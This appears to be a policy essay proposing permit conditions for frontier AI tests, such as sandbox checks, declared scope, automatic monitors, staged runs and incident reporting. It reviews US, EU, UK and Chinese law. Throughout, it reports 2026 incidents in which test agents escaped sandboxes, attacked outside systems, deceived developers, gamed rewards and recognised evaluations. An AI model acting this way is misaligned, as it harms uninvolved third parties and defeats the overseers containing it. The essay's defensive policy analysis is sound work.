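The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would require companies to submit to independent safety checks while training and developing a model, not only when deploying it, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This shutdown power is the closest California has come to treating an AI test like a road test, although the proposal doesn't include a permit.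 The recommendations are not law, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. But Arnold and Llerena point out that New York, California and Illinois define "critical safety incident" identically, so an incident outside one state's definition is outside all three.

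In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that was originally broader than California's SB 53. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack easily meets the first of these conditions. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that the bill also had higher penalties than California's law. The governor signed it on condition that the legislature bring it closer to SB 53. This gave companies consistent rules across states, but it removed the definition better suited to tests.

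### The EU's exemption for testing

The EU's AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts an AI system or model on the market or into service, because its drafters wanted to avoid burdening research. This exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

Article 60 sets out how companies may conduct such tests on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. It is the part of the Act most like a testing permit. A company must:

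- send a testing plan to the national authority and get its approval, which it can generally assume after 30 days without an answer;
- register the test in an EU database;
- finish within six months, or extend once for another six with notice and an explanation;
- obtain informed consent from the people taking part, with an exception for some police uses;
- have qualified people oversee the test, and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

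The authority can demand information and make unannounced inspections. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and either reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test. Participants can withdraw at any time, and the company remains liable for damage under ordinary law.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In its proposal for the package, the European Commission also proposed opening Article 60 to AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices.

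Most capability evaluations probably fall outside the Act's definition of real-world testing. The Act defines it as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose", outside a laboratory or simulation, partly to check that the system complies with the Act. Evaluators who remove a model's filters to see how well it can hack aren't testing it for its intended purpose or checking its compliance. AISI's agent evaluation resembled a real-world test because its agents could reach real people on the open internet, and did, but their targets were meant to be simulated.

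If a court took a broader view, the exemption for testing would no longer apply, but Article 60's permit scheme probably wouldn't replace it. Article 60 governs tests of listed high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent attacking a practice network isn't on the list.

The consent rule would fit badly as well. The Act requires consent from the people who participate in the test. Someone who applies for a job through an experimental screening system is a participant and can refuse. A stranger whose server an agent attacks never agreed to participate, and nobody could have asked in advance because nobody knew which server the agent would attack. Article 60 protects participants like drug-trial patients much better than bystanders like Elaine Herzberg.

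### What the EU asks of general-purpose models

The AI Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate these models, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

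The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It doesn't mention hacking as such. A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. Its deadlines for a first report run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

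| Type of incident | First report under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company has twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, perhaps because a breach can spread while the developer is still investigating it.

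On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The Code's five-day deadline would have required a report by 25 July. SB 53 would have required one by 4 August if the attack had qualified, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have ended on 23 July.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the incident, so Europe's rules seem to have worked better here than California's. But Europe's rules don't require an independent investigation, and the one in August depended on OpenAI's invitation.

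The duty's scope is also uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two other cases that became known later, the RubyGems incident in May 2026 and the breach of an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI did not report the first to the EU's AI Office and hasn't said whether it reported the second. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this, and would prefer regulators to interpret the duty in light of its purpose of keeping them informed.

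The duties may also not cover unreleased models, because they fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and a research prototype that stays inside OpenAI may never reach any market. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, so its legal duty to report may have depended on the small minority of agents that weren't copies of the prototype. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it owed the EU no report, even though Hugging Face would have been no better off.

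Meta has refused to sign the Code. It still has to comply with the Act, but it has to show that it complies in some other way, and the Code's five-day deadline doesn't bind it.

### China, Britain and the United States

China's 2023 measures on generative AI similarly apply to services once they are offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. A company that wants to test a self-driving car on a Chinese street must first have the local authorities confirm its declaration, but the 2023 measures have no such step for testing an AI agent.

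Since November 2025, China has generally given network operators four hours to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents they suffer. So if a developer's AI agents broke into a Chinese company's network during a test, the authorities might hear about it first from the victim.

Britain has no statute on frontier AI testing. Developers voluntarily give Britain's AISI access to new models, and the US has a similar arrangement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test major models before and after release. These agreements help governments learn what models can do, but developers don't need permission from either body to run their own evaluations.

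These laws also do not specify who supervises a government tester. AISI decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk, and no outside regulator had to approve the decision. SB 53 would not have helped, because its reporting duty falls on developers. A public body has less commercial reason to skip precautions, but AISI's July test shows that it can still misjudge a risk to the public.

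The US government has put more pressure on developers since the summer but has created few new legal duties. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a new White House task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put a senior defence official in charge of designing a way for them to do so, but its statement doesn't by itself create a penalty for companies that fail to disclose. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for incidents during training.

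The federal government has meanwhile resisted state regulation. An executive order in December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes this opposition to fear that overregulation would slow AI development, but also finds an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. These frameworks are useful for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to use, but may contain very little about whether the machines used to evaluate it can reach the internet.

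### Hacking laws and lawsuits

Testers must obey the ordinary law against hacking even where no special rule applies. A person who did what OpenAI's agents did would be in serious legal trouble. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the attack would probably have violated the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if a foreign state had carried it out deliberately.

Intent would be hard to prove under that Act, because its main offences require someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. OpenAI's staff intended their agents to attack targets inside a sandbox, and a model can't be a defendant. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 raises a similar problem, since its basic offence requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised. A prosecutor would have a better case against a company that kept running a test after learning that its agents were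 attacking strangers. California's attorney general is investigating the OpenAI attack and may learn more about what the company knew.

The victims could also sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some civil claims when losses reach $5,000 in a year, but it rules out claims for negligent software design. A victim would more naturally sue for negligence, and would have to show that the tester failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. The warning signs in May and June would help a claim against OpenAI, because they made the attack easier to foresee. After the disclosures of July 2026, any tester will find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen such an accident.

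But American courts often refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, where nobody is hurt and no physical property is damaged. A person hit by a test car therefore has a much more conventional case than a company whose computers are broken into. Most of the cost of a break-in is financial, such as the time engineers spend tracing the intruder and replacing credentials. Someone who spent an evening fending off an agent that used false identities would have even less to claim for.

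The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover only products that a company has placed on the market or put into service. They too, therefore, probably don't cover a prototype in a test. Only individuals can claim compensation under the rules, so Hugging Face, as a company, couldn't use them.

Lawsuits are also a weak way to control tests because a victim has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI said so, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins. A tester that stays silent may therefore never face a claim. These laws also don't require an AI tester to show in advance that it could pay damages, as California requires of companies that test self-driving cars. This hardly matters for OpenAI or Anthropic, but a small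 evaluation contractor could cause more damage than it could pay for.

### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California could still adopt its November recommendations.

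They differ in how much they would affect a test:

| Proposal | Main features | Likely effect on tests |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Companies would probably still choose their own containment and monitoring |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | A model that stays in the laboratory would not need that approval |
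| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Officials could be present during tests, and victims would have a clearer claim |

The MONITOR Act is open to METR's objection because approval before release comes at the end of the testing phase. Requiring approval would be a large change in American policy and could stop a dangerous model from reaching customers. It would also give developers a reason to run more evaluations to win approval, and some of those would involve agents with their filters removed. The regulator's power to block dangerous models might extend to an unreleased one, but officials would first have to learn that it was dangerous.

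The SAFE AI Act does more about the test itself. An evaluator working inside OpenAI in late June might have questioned the decision to let the run continue after the alert. Liability for unintended actions would remove much of the argument about intent, and would apply most naturally to cases like Hugging Face, where a company's agents did something the company did not want. It would also give developers a financial reason to check their sandboxes. The draft's main drawback is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028.

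## Which permit conditions fit tests of frontier models

California's road permit combines many conditions, and each works because of some fact about cars. A test driver can protect pedestrians, for example, partly because one person has only one car to watch. If the corresponding fact is false for AI evaluations, a legislature that copied the condition would create paperwork without protecting anyone.

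Anthropic already applies a private version of permit conditions to outside testers. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) lists practices that it has asked every outside organisation to adopt when testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers should check that the sandbox is isolated before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, tell the agent what is out of scope, and use a monitor that can end the run. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the July incidents and resumed them with these practices in place. It says it also follows these practices internally.

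### When an AI test would need a permit

A self-driving car needs a permit once it drives itself on a public road, where it can hurt people who haven't agreed to the test. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to driving on a public road is contact with computer systems that the tester doesn't own.

California's permit trigger works only if the company knows where its car is, but most of the testers in the 2026 incidents were wrong about what their agents could reach. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic intended its agents to be online, so neither would have applied for a permit to access other people's systems.

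A better trigger would be whether the agent could reach outside systems, whatever the tester intended. A tester would need a permit unless it had checked that the agent couldn't reach them. This would also cover training runs and internal use, since it doesn't depend on why the agent is running. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. In October Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for all its internal evaluations, whatever their purpose, until it could guarantee control of its agents, according to *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026).

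Possible contact alone would be too broad a trigger, because customers' agents routinely visit other people's websites. Anthropic exempts customers who use models with their safeguards on, such as Claude Fable 5. A permit could similarly apply only when the model is unreleased or its filters are off. With that limit, the road trigger would work well for tests of frontier models.

### Closed tests, scope and solvable tasks

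California makes companies test self-driving cars under controlled conditions first, so that crude faults appear while only employees are nearby. This works because a car doesn't detect whether it is on an airfield or a street, whereas a model might recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised the test it was taking and obtained the answers.

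A model might behave better when it suspects it is being tested. It might also behave worse, as Mythos 5 apparently did when it persuaded itself that real systems were simulated. So bad behaviour in a closed test is a good reason to keep the model offline, but good behaviour is only weak evidence that it would be safe online.

Closed testing is much more useful for checking the sandbox, since whether a machine can reach the internet doesn't depend on what the model believes. Anthropic wants testers to examine the configuration and then have the model try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Staff should supervise this test closely and run it offline, ideally inside a second sandbox. Even a large developer needs such checks. When Anthropic searched its recent evaluations, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a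 compromise outside the sandbox. A permit should therefore require prior closed testing, mainly to check the sandbox.

A declared scope limits an agent roughly as an operational design domain limits a driverless car. The car's maker can program it to stop at the edge of its domain, but an agent may ignore a written boundary. OpenAI's instructions ruled out everything except the specified flaw, but its agents still attacked Hugging Face. So the tester has to set the boundary in the network controls as well as the prompt.

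The wording of the prompt still matters. Anthropic tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second statement turns out to be false, an agent that finds itself online has reason to think that what it sees is simulated. AISI had not specifically told its agents not to deceive people or use the open internet against them, because it had not been clear that earlier models needed such instructions.

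A written scope takes almost no effort to write and is worth requiring even if some agents ignore it, because a monitor can compare each action with the scope and a regulator can use it to decide whether a test went wrong.

Road permits have no equivalent of Anthropic's rule about solvable tasks, probably because cars, unlike agents, don't often look for an unauthorised way to reach a goal when they can't reach it otherwise. AISI is adding a similar check, which is difficult for the hardest tasks because a task that no model has solved may still be solvable. The tester could show that it is by having a person complete it by the permitted route. Researchers who want to see how an agent reacts to an impossible task should give it one only in a sealed sandbox.

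### Supervising thousands of runs

A test driver watches one car and can usually take over within a few seconds. An AI evaluation may involve hundreds of agents working at once, day and night. If one person could follow ten agents, OpenAI would have needed about 120 people on every shift to follow the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages in its evaluation.

Reading the records afterwards is hardly easier. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI scanned about 40,000 records of past evaluations, containing close to four million messages. At ten seconds per message, one person would need about 11,000 hours, or roughly six working years, to read them all.

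Software therefore has to do most of the monitoring. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a monitor for its own evaluations that checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks these actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person, so nobody has to react faster than the agent.

Automatic stopping also suits AI tests better than it suits cars, because a false alarm can cause a crash in a car but only wastes some computer time in an evaluation. An evaluator can therefore use a much more sensitive monitor. Suppose it makes 10,000 runs, of which five go out of scope, and its monitor stops 95% of those five and 1% of the harmless runs. The monitor would stop four or five out-of-scope runs and about 100 harmless ones.

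Training runs need more care, because a model that loses reward whenever the monitor stops it might learn to avoid the monitor. Anthropic says it modified the version of the monitor it uses in training so as not to encourage this.

People still have to decide what happens after an alert, and they can be too lenient. OpenAI's staff let a run continue in June after tracing an alert to it. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. A permit could help by stating in advance which events must stop a run, so that the engineer on call doesn't have to weigh the lost work against the risk.

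California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* offers a useful model for staffing. It requires a company whose cars may ask remote assistants for help to describe how it decides how many assistants to have available at any time. An AI tester could similarly explain how many alerts it expects and who will answer them overnight.

Some security officials already treat supervision as a basic requirement. In July, ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, listed live monitoring, alerts, logs and a way to halt agents among the controls organisations might use. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees a lack of monitoring as the common failure in the 2026 incidents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. If a legislature copied only one condition from road-testing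 permits, it should probably require a supervisor that can stop the test, although for AI the supervisor would be mostly software.

### Versions and stages

California uses a car's software version to trace incidents, but AI models change faster than car software. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model had learned to game its rewards. If a model's behaviour can change noticeably in three days, a permit for one exact version could be out of date within a week.

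A model's version also explains less about how it behaves than a car's does, because the same model may behave very differently with other instructions or filters. It would make more sense to automatically record the whole set-up for every run, including the model version, filters, prompt, tools and network rules. The tester wouldn't need permission for each change. The record wouldn't prevent harm by itself, but it would help investigators trace an attack to a test.

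Enlarging a test in stages limits how many people it can harm before anyone understands the product. This approach relies on the early stages revealing the important problems, and whether they do depends on how common those problems are.

The premise holds quite well for AISI's test. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs contained out-of-scope actions. If AISI had reviewed the first ten runs before starting more, the chance that at least one contained such an action would have been 1 − (34/43)¹⁰, or about 90%. The true chance may be lower because the runs were not fully independent.

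The premise fails for Anthropic's tests. Its July review found one bad run in about 23,500. At that rate, Anthropic would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. A cautious first stage will therefore usually miss a model that misbehaves rarely, though it can reveal one that misbehaves often.

An AI test can also expand by giving the agent more access, which may matter more than the number of runs. The agent could start in a sealed sandbox, then be allowed to download from a few approved sites, and get live internet access only if the test question requires it. Tests of a much more capable model should start again in the sealed sandbox. A rule like this would have forced AISI to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

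### Safety cases, insurance and notice

A safety case works if the company can break its claim into parts that an outsider can check. In an AI evaluation, claims about the test are much easier to break down this way than claims about the model.

In a written safety case, a tester might claim that its agents can't reach the internet and cite the results of its sandbox checks as evidence. It might also claim that its monitor would end a forbidden run within a minute, and support this by planting forbidden actions in some practice runs. Anthropic admits that in the July incidents it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A reviewer of a written safety case could have noticed this before the test, because the whole case would have rested on one claim.

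It would be much harder to show that a model wouldn't exploit a gap in its containment if it found one. Nobody can reliably show this yet, so the permit shouldn't depend on it. AISI now similarly says that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay inside. But a safety case for the containment and monitoring is well worth requiring.

Insurance is less useful at present. California's requirement of $5 million in cover helps injured people only if they have a good legal claim. Victims of an AI test often lose only time and money and may have no such claim. In that case, an insurer that pays only what the tester legally owes might pay nothing. Martin is wary of rushing to legislate after every incident and thinks better monitoring and clearer civil liability may deal with the immediate failures in testing. If liability became clearer, insurance would be a sensible condition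 for small contractors, and insurers would have their own reasons to inspect the sandbox.

The amount is also hard to choose, because a fixed $5 million might be far too much for one test and far too little for another. A car crash usually harms a few people in one place, whereas a malicious package from one of Anthropic's runs reached 15 systems in about an hour.

Requiring advance notice to those affected mostly doesn't work for tests of frontier models. A robotaxi company can tell officials in Sacramento which streets it will use, but an agent has no fixed location. One of Anthropic's research models scanned about 9,000 targets in a single run, and nobody could have notified their owners beforehand.

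A tester that deliberately uses the live internet could at least make its agents identifiable by labeling their traffic with a contact address. A website owner who noticed something odd would know whom to contact. The tester could add the label after the traffic leaves the sandbox, so that the agent doesn't see it and conclude that it is in a test. The label would make a test of attacking skill less realistic, because defenders might block the traffic at once, but that seems acceptable when the defenders haven't agreed to take part.

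### Suspending part of a test

California can restrict part of a company's testing instead of stopping all of it. This works if the regulator can separate the dangerous part from the rest, which is even easier with AI. A tester can switch off internet access in an afternoon, or withdraw one model and keep testing six others.

Anthropic has already done much of this voluntarily. It stopped its cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and at the end of August some of those environments were still waiting for a manual review. The weakness of a voluntary suspension is that the company, not a regulator, decides when it ends.

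Suspending all tests of an AI model could do some harm, because the developer would still have the model, and might already be using it internally, while everyone would know less about it. Suspending a robotaxi company's permit, by contrast, takes its test cars off the street. A regulator should therefore usually cut off the AI agents' outside access and let tests continue in a sealed environment. It also needs the power to restrict internal use, since the developer could otherwise put the same agents back online as office assistants. With those two changes, graded suspension fits AI tests at least as well as it fits car tests.

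### Inspectors by invitation

All of these conditions depend on someone checking that the tester follows them. FAA inspectors can look at an experimental aircraft, but no government inspector has a similar right to watch an AI evaluation. Some developers have invited outsiders instead.

In June 2026 outsiders had much less freedom. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Someone who works in the building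 can see these things, which can't be learned from a finished model alone.

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access, granting six METR staff access in October similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the arrangement and compares the METR staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal is justified.

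Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and readers of METR's next report needed to know about the redactions.

In November, OpenAI announced a narrower pilot with four outside groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the group has six people at OpenAI for four months, examining training, evaluations and internal use, and may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

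OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that the access fell short of the promise. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, by 4 December, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo could not tell whether the models might act against users or whether safeguards would detect this.

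*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison between METR and bank examiners. It argues that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it would check, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. An accountant with similar social ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The point about authority seems the most serious, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

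A permit would largely solve that problem. If access for inspectors were a condition of testing, a developer that narrowed it would risk losing its permission to test, and the regulator could choose the inspectors. Staffing would still be a problem. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, an automated first pass picked out 9.2 million records for closer review, and Anthropic used Claude to review them. A handful of inspectors can check whether the monitor works and whether staff obey the stop rules, but they can't read all the runs.

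### A permit for AISI's July test

AISI's comparison of two cyber ranges is a good case to try these conditions on, because AISI has described its set-up and its mistakes in detail. A permit for the test, in plain words, might have contained these terms:

| Permit condition | Probable effect in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents may download tools from approved sites. They may not post, upload files, send messages or open accounts. | Would have blocked the malicious code submission, the false identities and the files sent to strangers |
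| Someone outside the test team checks these limits before the first run. | Little, since AISI knew the connection was open; would have caught a mistake like Anthropic's |
| Every prompt names the permitted targets and forbids contact with anyone else. | Might have reduced the out-of-scope actions, but Mythos 5 would probably have continued some of them |
| Staff confirm that each task has a permitted solution and that the prompt describes it correctly. | Would have removed the faulty prompts, which explain only some of the bad runs |
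| A monitor checks every action against the scope, blocks violations and ends the run. A named person answers alerts at any hour. | Would probably have stopped the first bad run on 25 July, three days before the security alert |
| AISI makes ten runs with each model and reviews them before making more. | About a 90% chance of revealing the problem with Mythos 5 early |
| Any contact with an outsider stops all runs with that model until AISI has reviewed it. | Would have kept later agents from reusing what an earlier one had left online |
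| AISI records the full set-up of every run and labels outgoing traffic with a contact address. | Might have let GitHub or the maintainer complain sooner |
| AISI compensates outsiders for losses up to $5 million. | Would have prevented nothing, but could have paid people for the time they spent fending off the agent |

The limit on what agents could send would probably have prevented most of the harm with little loss to AISI, since the agents could still have downloaded their tools. If AISI had wanted to know whether the agents would try to trick people, staff could have played the maintainers in a copy of the website. The monitor is the best second defence, because the network rules may contain mistakes.

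AISI has since adopted several of these ideas on its own. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of treating it as the default, and AISI is introducing live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. It also says evaluators should assume a capable model may try to exceed its remit. However, AISI can still begin a test without outside approval.

It is also unclear who would issue the permit. Road permits are designed for cases where the regulator and the tester are different organisations, but AISI is a government body with more expertise in these tests than most possible regulators. If it licensed itself, the permit would be little more than an internal checklist. Drug trials are a useful precedent, because a British public hospital that wants to test a new medicine still needs approval from the medicines regulator and an ethics committee. The National Cyber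 Security Centre might be able to review AISI's containment, but it is also part of the government, so it would help to add an outside reviewer with the power to refuse the permit.

### Objections to licensing tests

The most obvious drawback of a permit is slower safety research. AISI's test exposed behaviour that the institute had not seen so clearly before. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described the test to Scientific American as "good science and reasonable practice", although he thought purpose-built monitoring should have run from the start. If every evaluation had to wait thirty days, like a drug trial, the results might arrive after the developer had released the model.

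A class permit would avoid most of this delay. It would cover every test of a certain kind, much as California lets a company drive for two years without approving each trip. The regulator could approve an evaluator's sandbox, monitor and stop rules once, and the evaluator could then run any test that fitted within them. The evaluator would apply again only for something new, such as live internet access. The first application would still take time, and so would any test that didn't fit the class.

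Restricting internet access also makes tests less realistic, which is a harder problem. Real attackers have the internet, and an evaluator who underestimates a model because it was offline may help a developer release something dangerous. But AISI's other evaluations already ran with tighter network controls, so open access can't be essential to most of this work. For the few questions that need it, the evaluator could apply for a specific permit with closer supervision. Anthropic's practices work roughly this way. It allows internet access for unreleased models only after deciding with the evaluator that they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

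Licensing would also favour large firms, since OpenAI can hire staff to fill in applications and a university group may not be able to. Tiered requirements would help smaller groups. California requires fewer test miles for slow vehicles, which can do less damage. An AI regulator could set tiers by what the model can do and what systems it can access. A weak model in a sealed sandbox would need no permit, while the most capable models, tested with filters off and a live connection, would get a full review.

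The difficulty is that an evaluation is often meant to find out how capable the model is. A regulator could assume that a new model is somewhat more capable than its predecessor until tests show otherwise. Shared standards, which an Anthropic spokesperson has called for, would also save small groups from designing their own containment.

Exempting sealed tests is attractive mainly because it would remove most evaluations from the permit system. The exemption is also the easiest part of the system to get wrong, because OpenAI had intended its tests to be sealed. It should therefore depend on a check of the sandbox rather than the tester's description of it. For the most capable cyber models, a check may not be enough, since an agent might find a flaw that the inspectors missed. Those tests should still have a monitor that can stop them, and the tester should notify the regulator even if it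 doesn't need approval.

Testers might also move abroad. An AI evaluator could do this more easily than Uber moved its cars to Arizona, because it only has to rent computers elsewhere. Moving might not remove the danger, since an agent in another country can reach the same servers.

A government could respond by regulating the supply of unfiltered models as well as the tests. Anthropic asks its partners to follow its practices wherever they are, and a law could likewise forbid developers to switch off a model's filters for anyone who lacked a permit or didn't accept equivalent conditions. The law would apply to foreign contractors and give a developer's own overseas office no advantage. It would also give developers an excuse to refuse access to evaluators they find inconvenient, so the regulator would need to hear complaints about refusals. It would not help with models whose weights anyone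 can download, because their developers no longer control who removes the filters.

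## A duty to report incidents in AI tests

A regulator that sets conditions for AI tests also has to find out whether they work. At present it would depend mostly on what testers choose to disclose. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad US requirement for developers to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

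For twelve years, California's road regulator counted disengagements, which are occasions when a human driver takes over from a self-driving car during testing. Companies could lower the count by intervening less, so a reporting duty for AI tests needs to be based on an event that companies can't reduce as easily.

### What the AI counterpart of a disengagement would be

The most literal counterpart is a person stopping a run, and it has the same flaw. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the right evaluation and let it continue, so they would have had no stop to report. People also stop runs for routine reasons, such as a software bug or an exhausted budget.

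Treating every monitor alert as a reportable incident would have covered the June warning, but it would produce far too many reports. Anthropic's widest search of its records flagged 9.2 million of 481 million for closer review and confirmed seven bad runs, one for every 1.3 million flagged records. A live monitor would probably be more selective than that search, which first looked only for signs of internet access. But a tester could still reduce the number of alerts it had to report by making its monitor less sensitive, and a regulator should not encourage that.

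Out-of-scope actions are more informative because they include trouble inside the sandbox, before anyone outside is at risk. Their weakness is that the tester writes the scope. Anthropic's prompts in its four incidents did not list the systems in scope, so on a literal reading the models exceeded no stated limit. A rule could address this by treating a target as out of scope unless the tester has listed it as in scope. The rule should also count runs rather than single actions, since OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a service meant for downloading software.

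Of the four measures, unauthorised contact with an outsider's system is the least open to dispute, because network records can show which machines an agent reached. But it misses everything an agent does before reaching an outside system. On 26 June, for example, agents took control of a shared service inside OpenAI, which was a serious warning but would not count under this measure.

OpenAI's account of its incident shows when each kind of event first occurred there:

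| Event | How a tester could lower the count | Likely volume | First known case at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person stops a run | Let runs continue | Moderate, mostly routine | About 5 July, when staff took the shared service offline |
| A monitor raises an alert | Make the monitor less sensitive | Very high | 27 June |
| An agent acts out of scope | Define the scope loosely | Moderate, if counted by run | 8 May, when an agent tried to get round a block on internet access |
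| An agent makes unauthorised contact with an outsider's system | Authorise more destinations, or keep poor network records | Low | 13 May, when an agent used a stranger's exposed login token on Hugging Face |

The two measures based on agents' actions would have applied about seven weeks before the first alert. But OpenAI pieced much of this together later, so it may not have been able to report the May events at the time.

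A sensible duty would combine these two measures. The tester would individually report every unauthorised contact and every serious near miss, such as an agent getting past one layer of containment or altering its own records. It would give monthly totals for runs with out-of-scope actions. It would keep records of alerts and human stops in its own files, where an inspector could check them.

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), proposed in August 2026 by an industry alliance of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, would set a similar threshold for reporting. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report unauthorised access to a third party's system, breaches of confidential information and certain near misses. They would also report an agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that this is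 unauthorised. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a tester would have to report an incident even if its model had believed it was in a simulation. This rule is right for a first report, since Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to judge what Mythos 5 had believed.

### Why the 2026 rates are not comparable

AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006, or 0.004%. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times higher, but the difference is almost no evidence of which organisation tested more safely.

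Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems, while AISI's count included failed attempts to deceive people and public messages that an agent left for other agents. By Anthropic's standard, AISI's total might have been close to zero.

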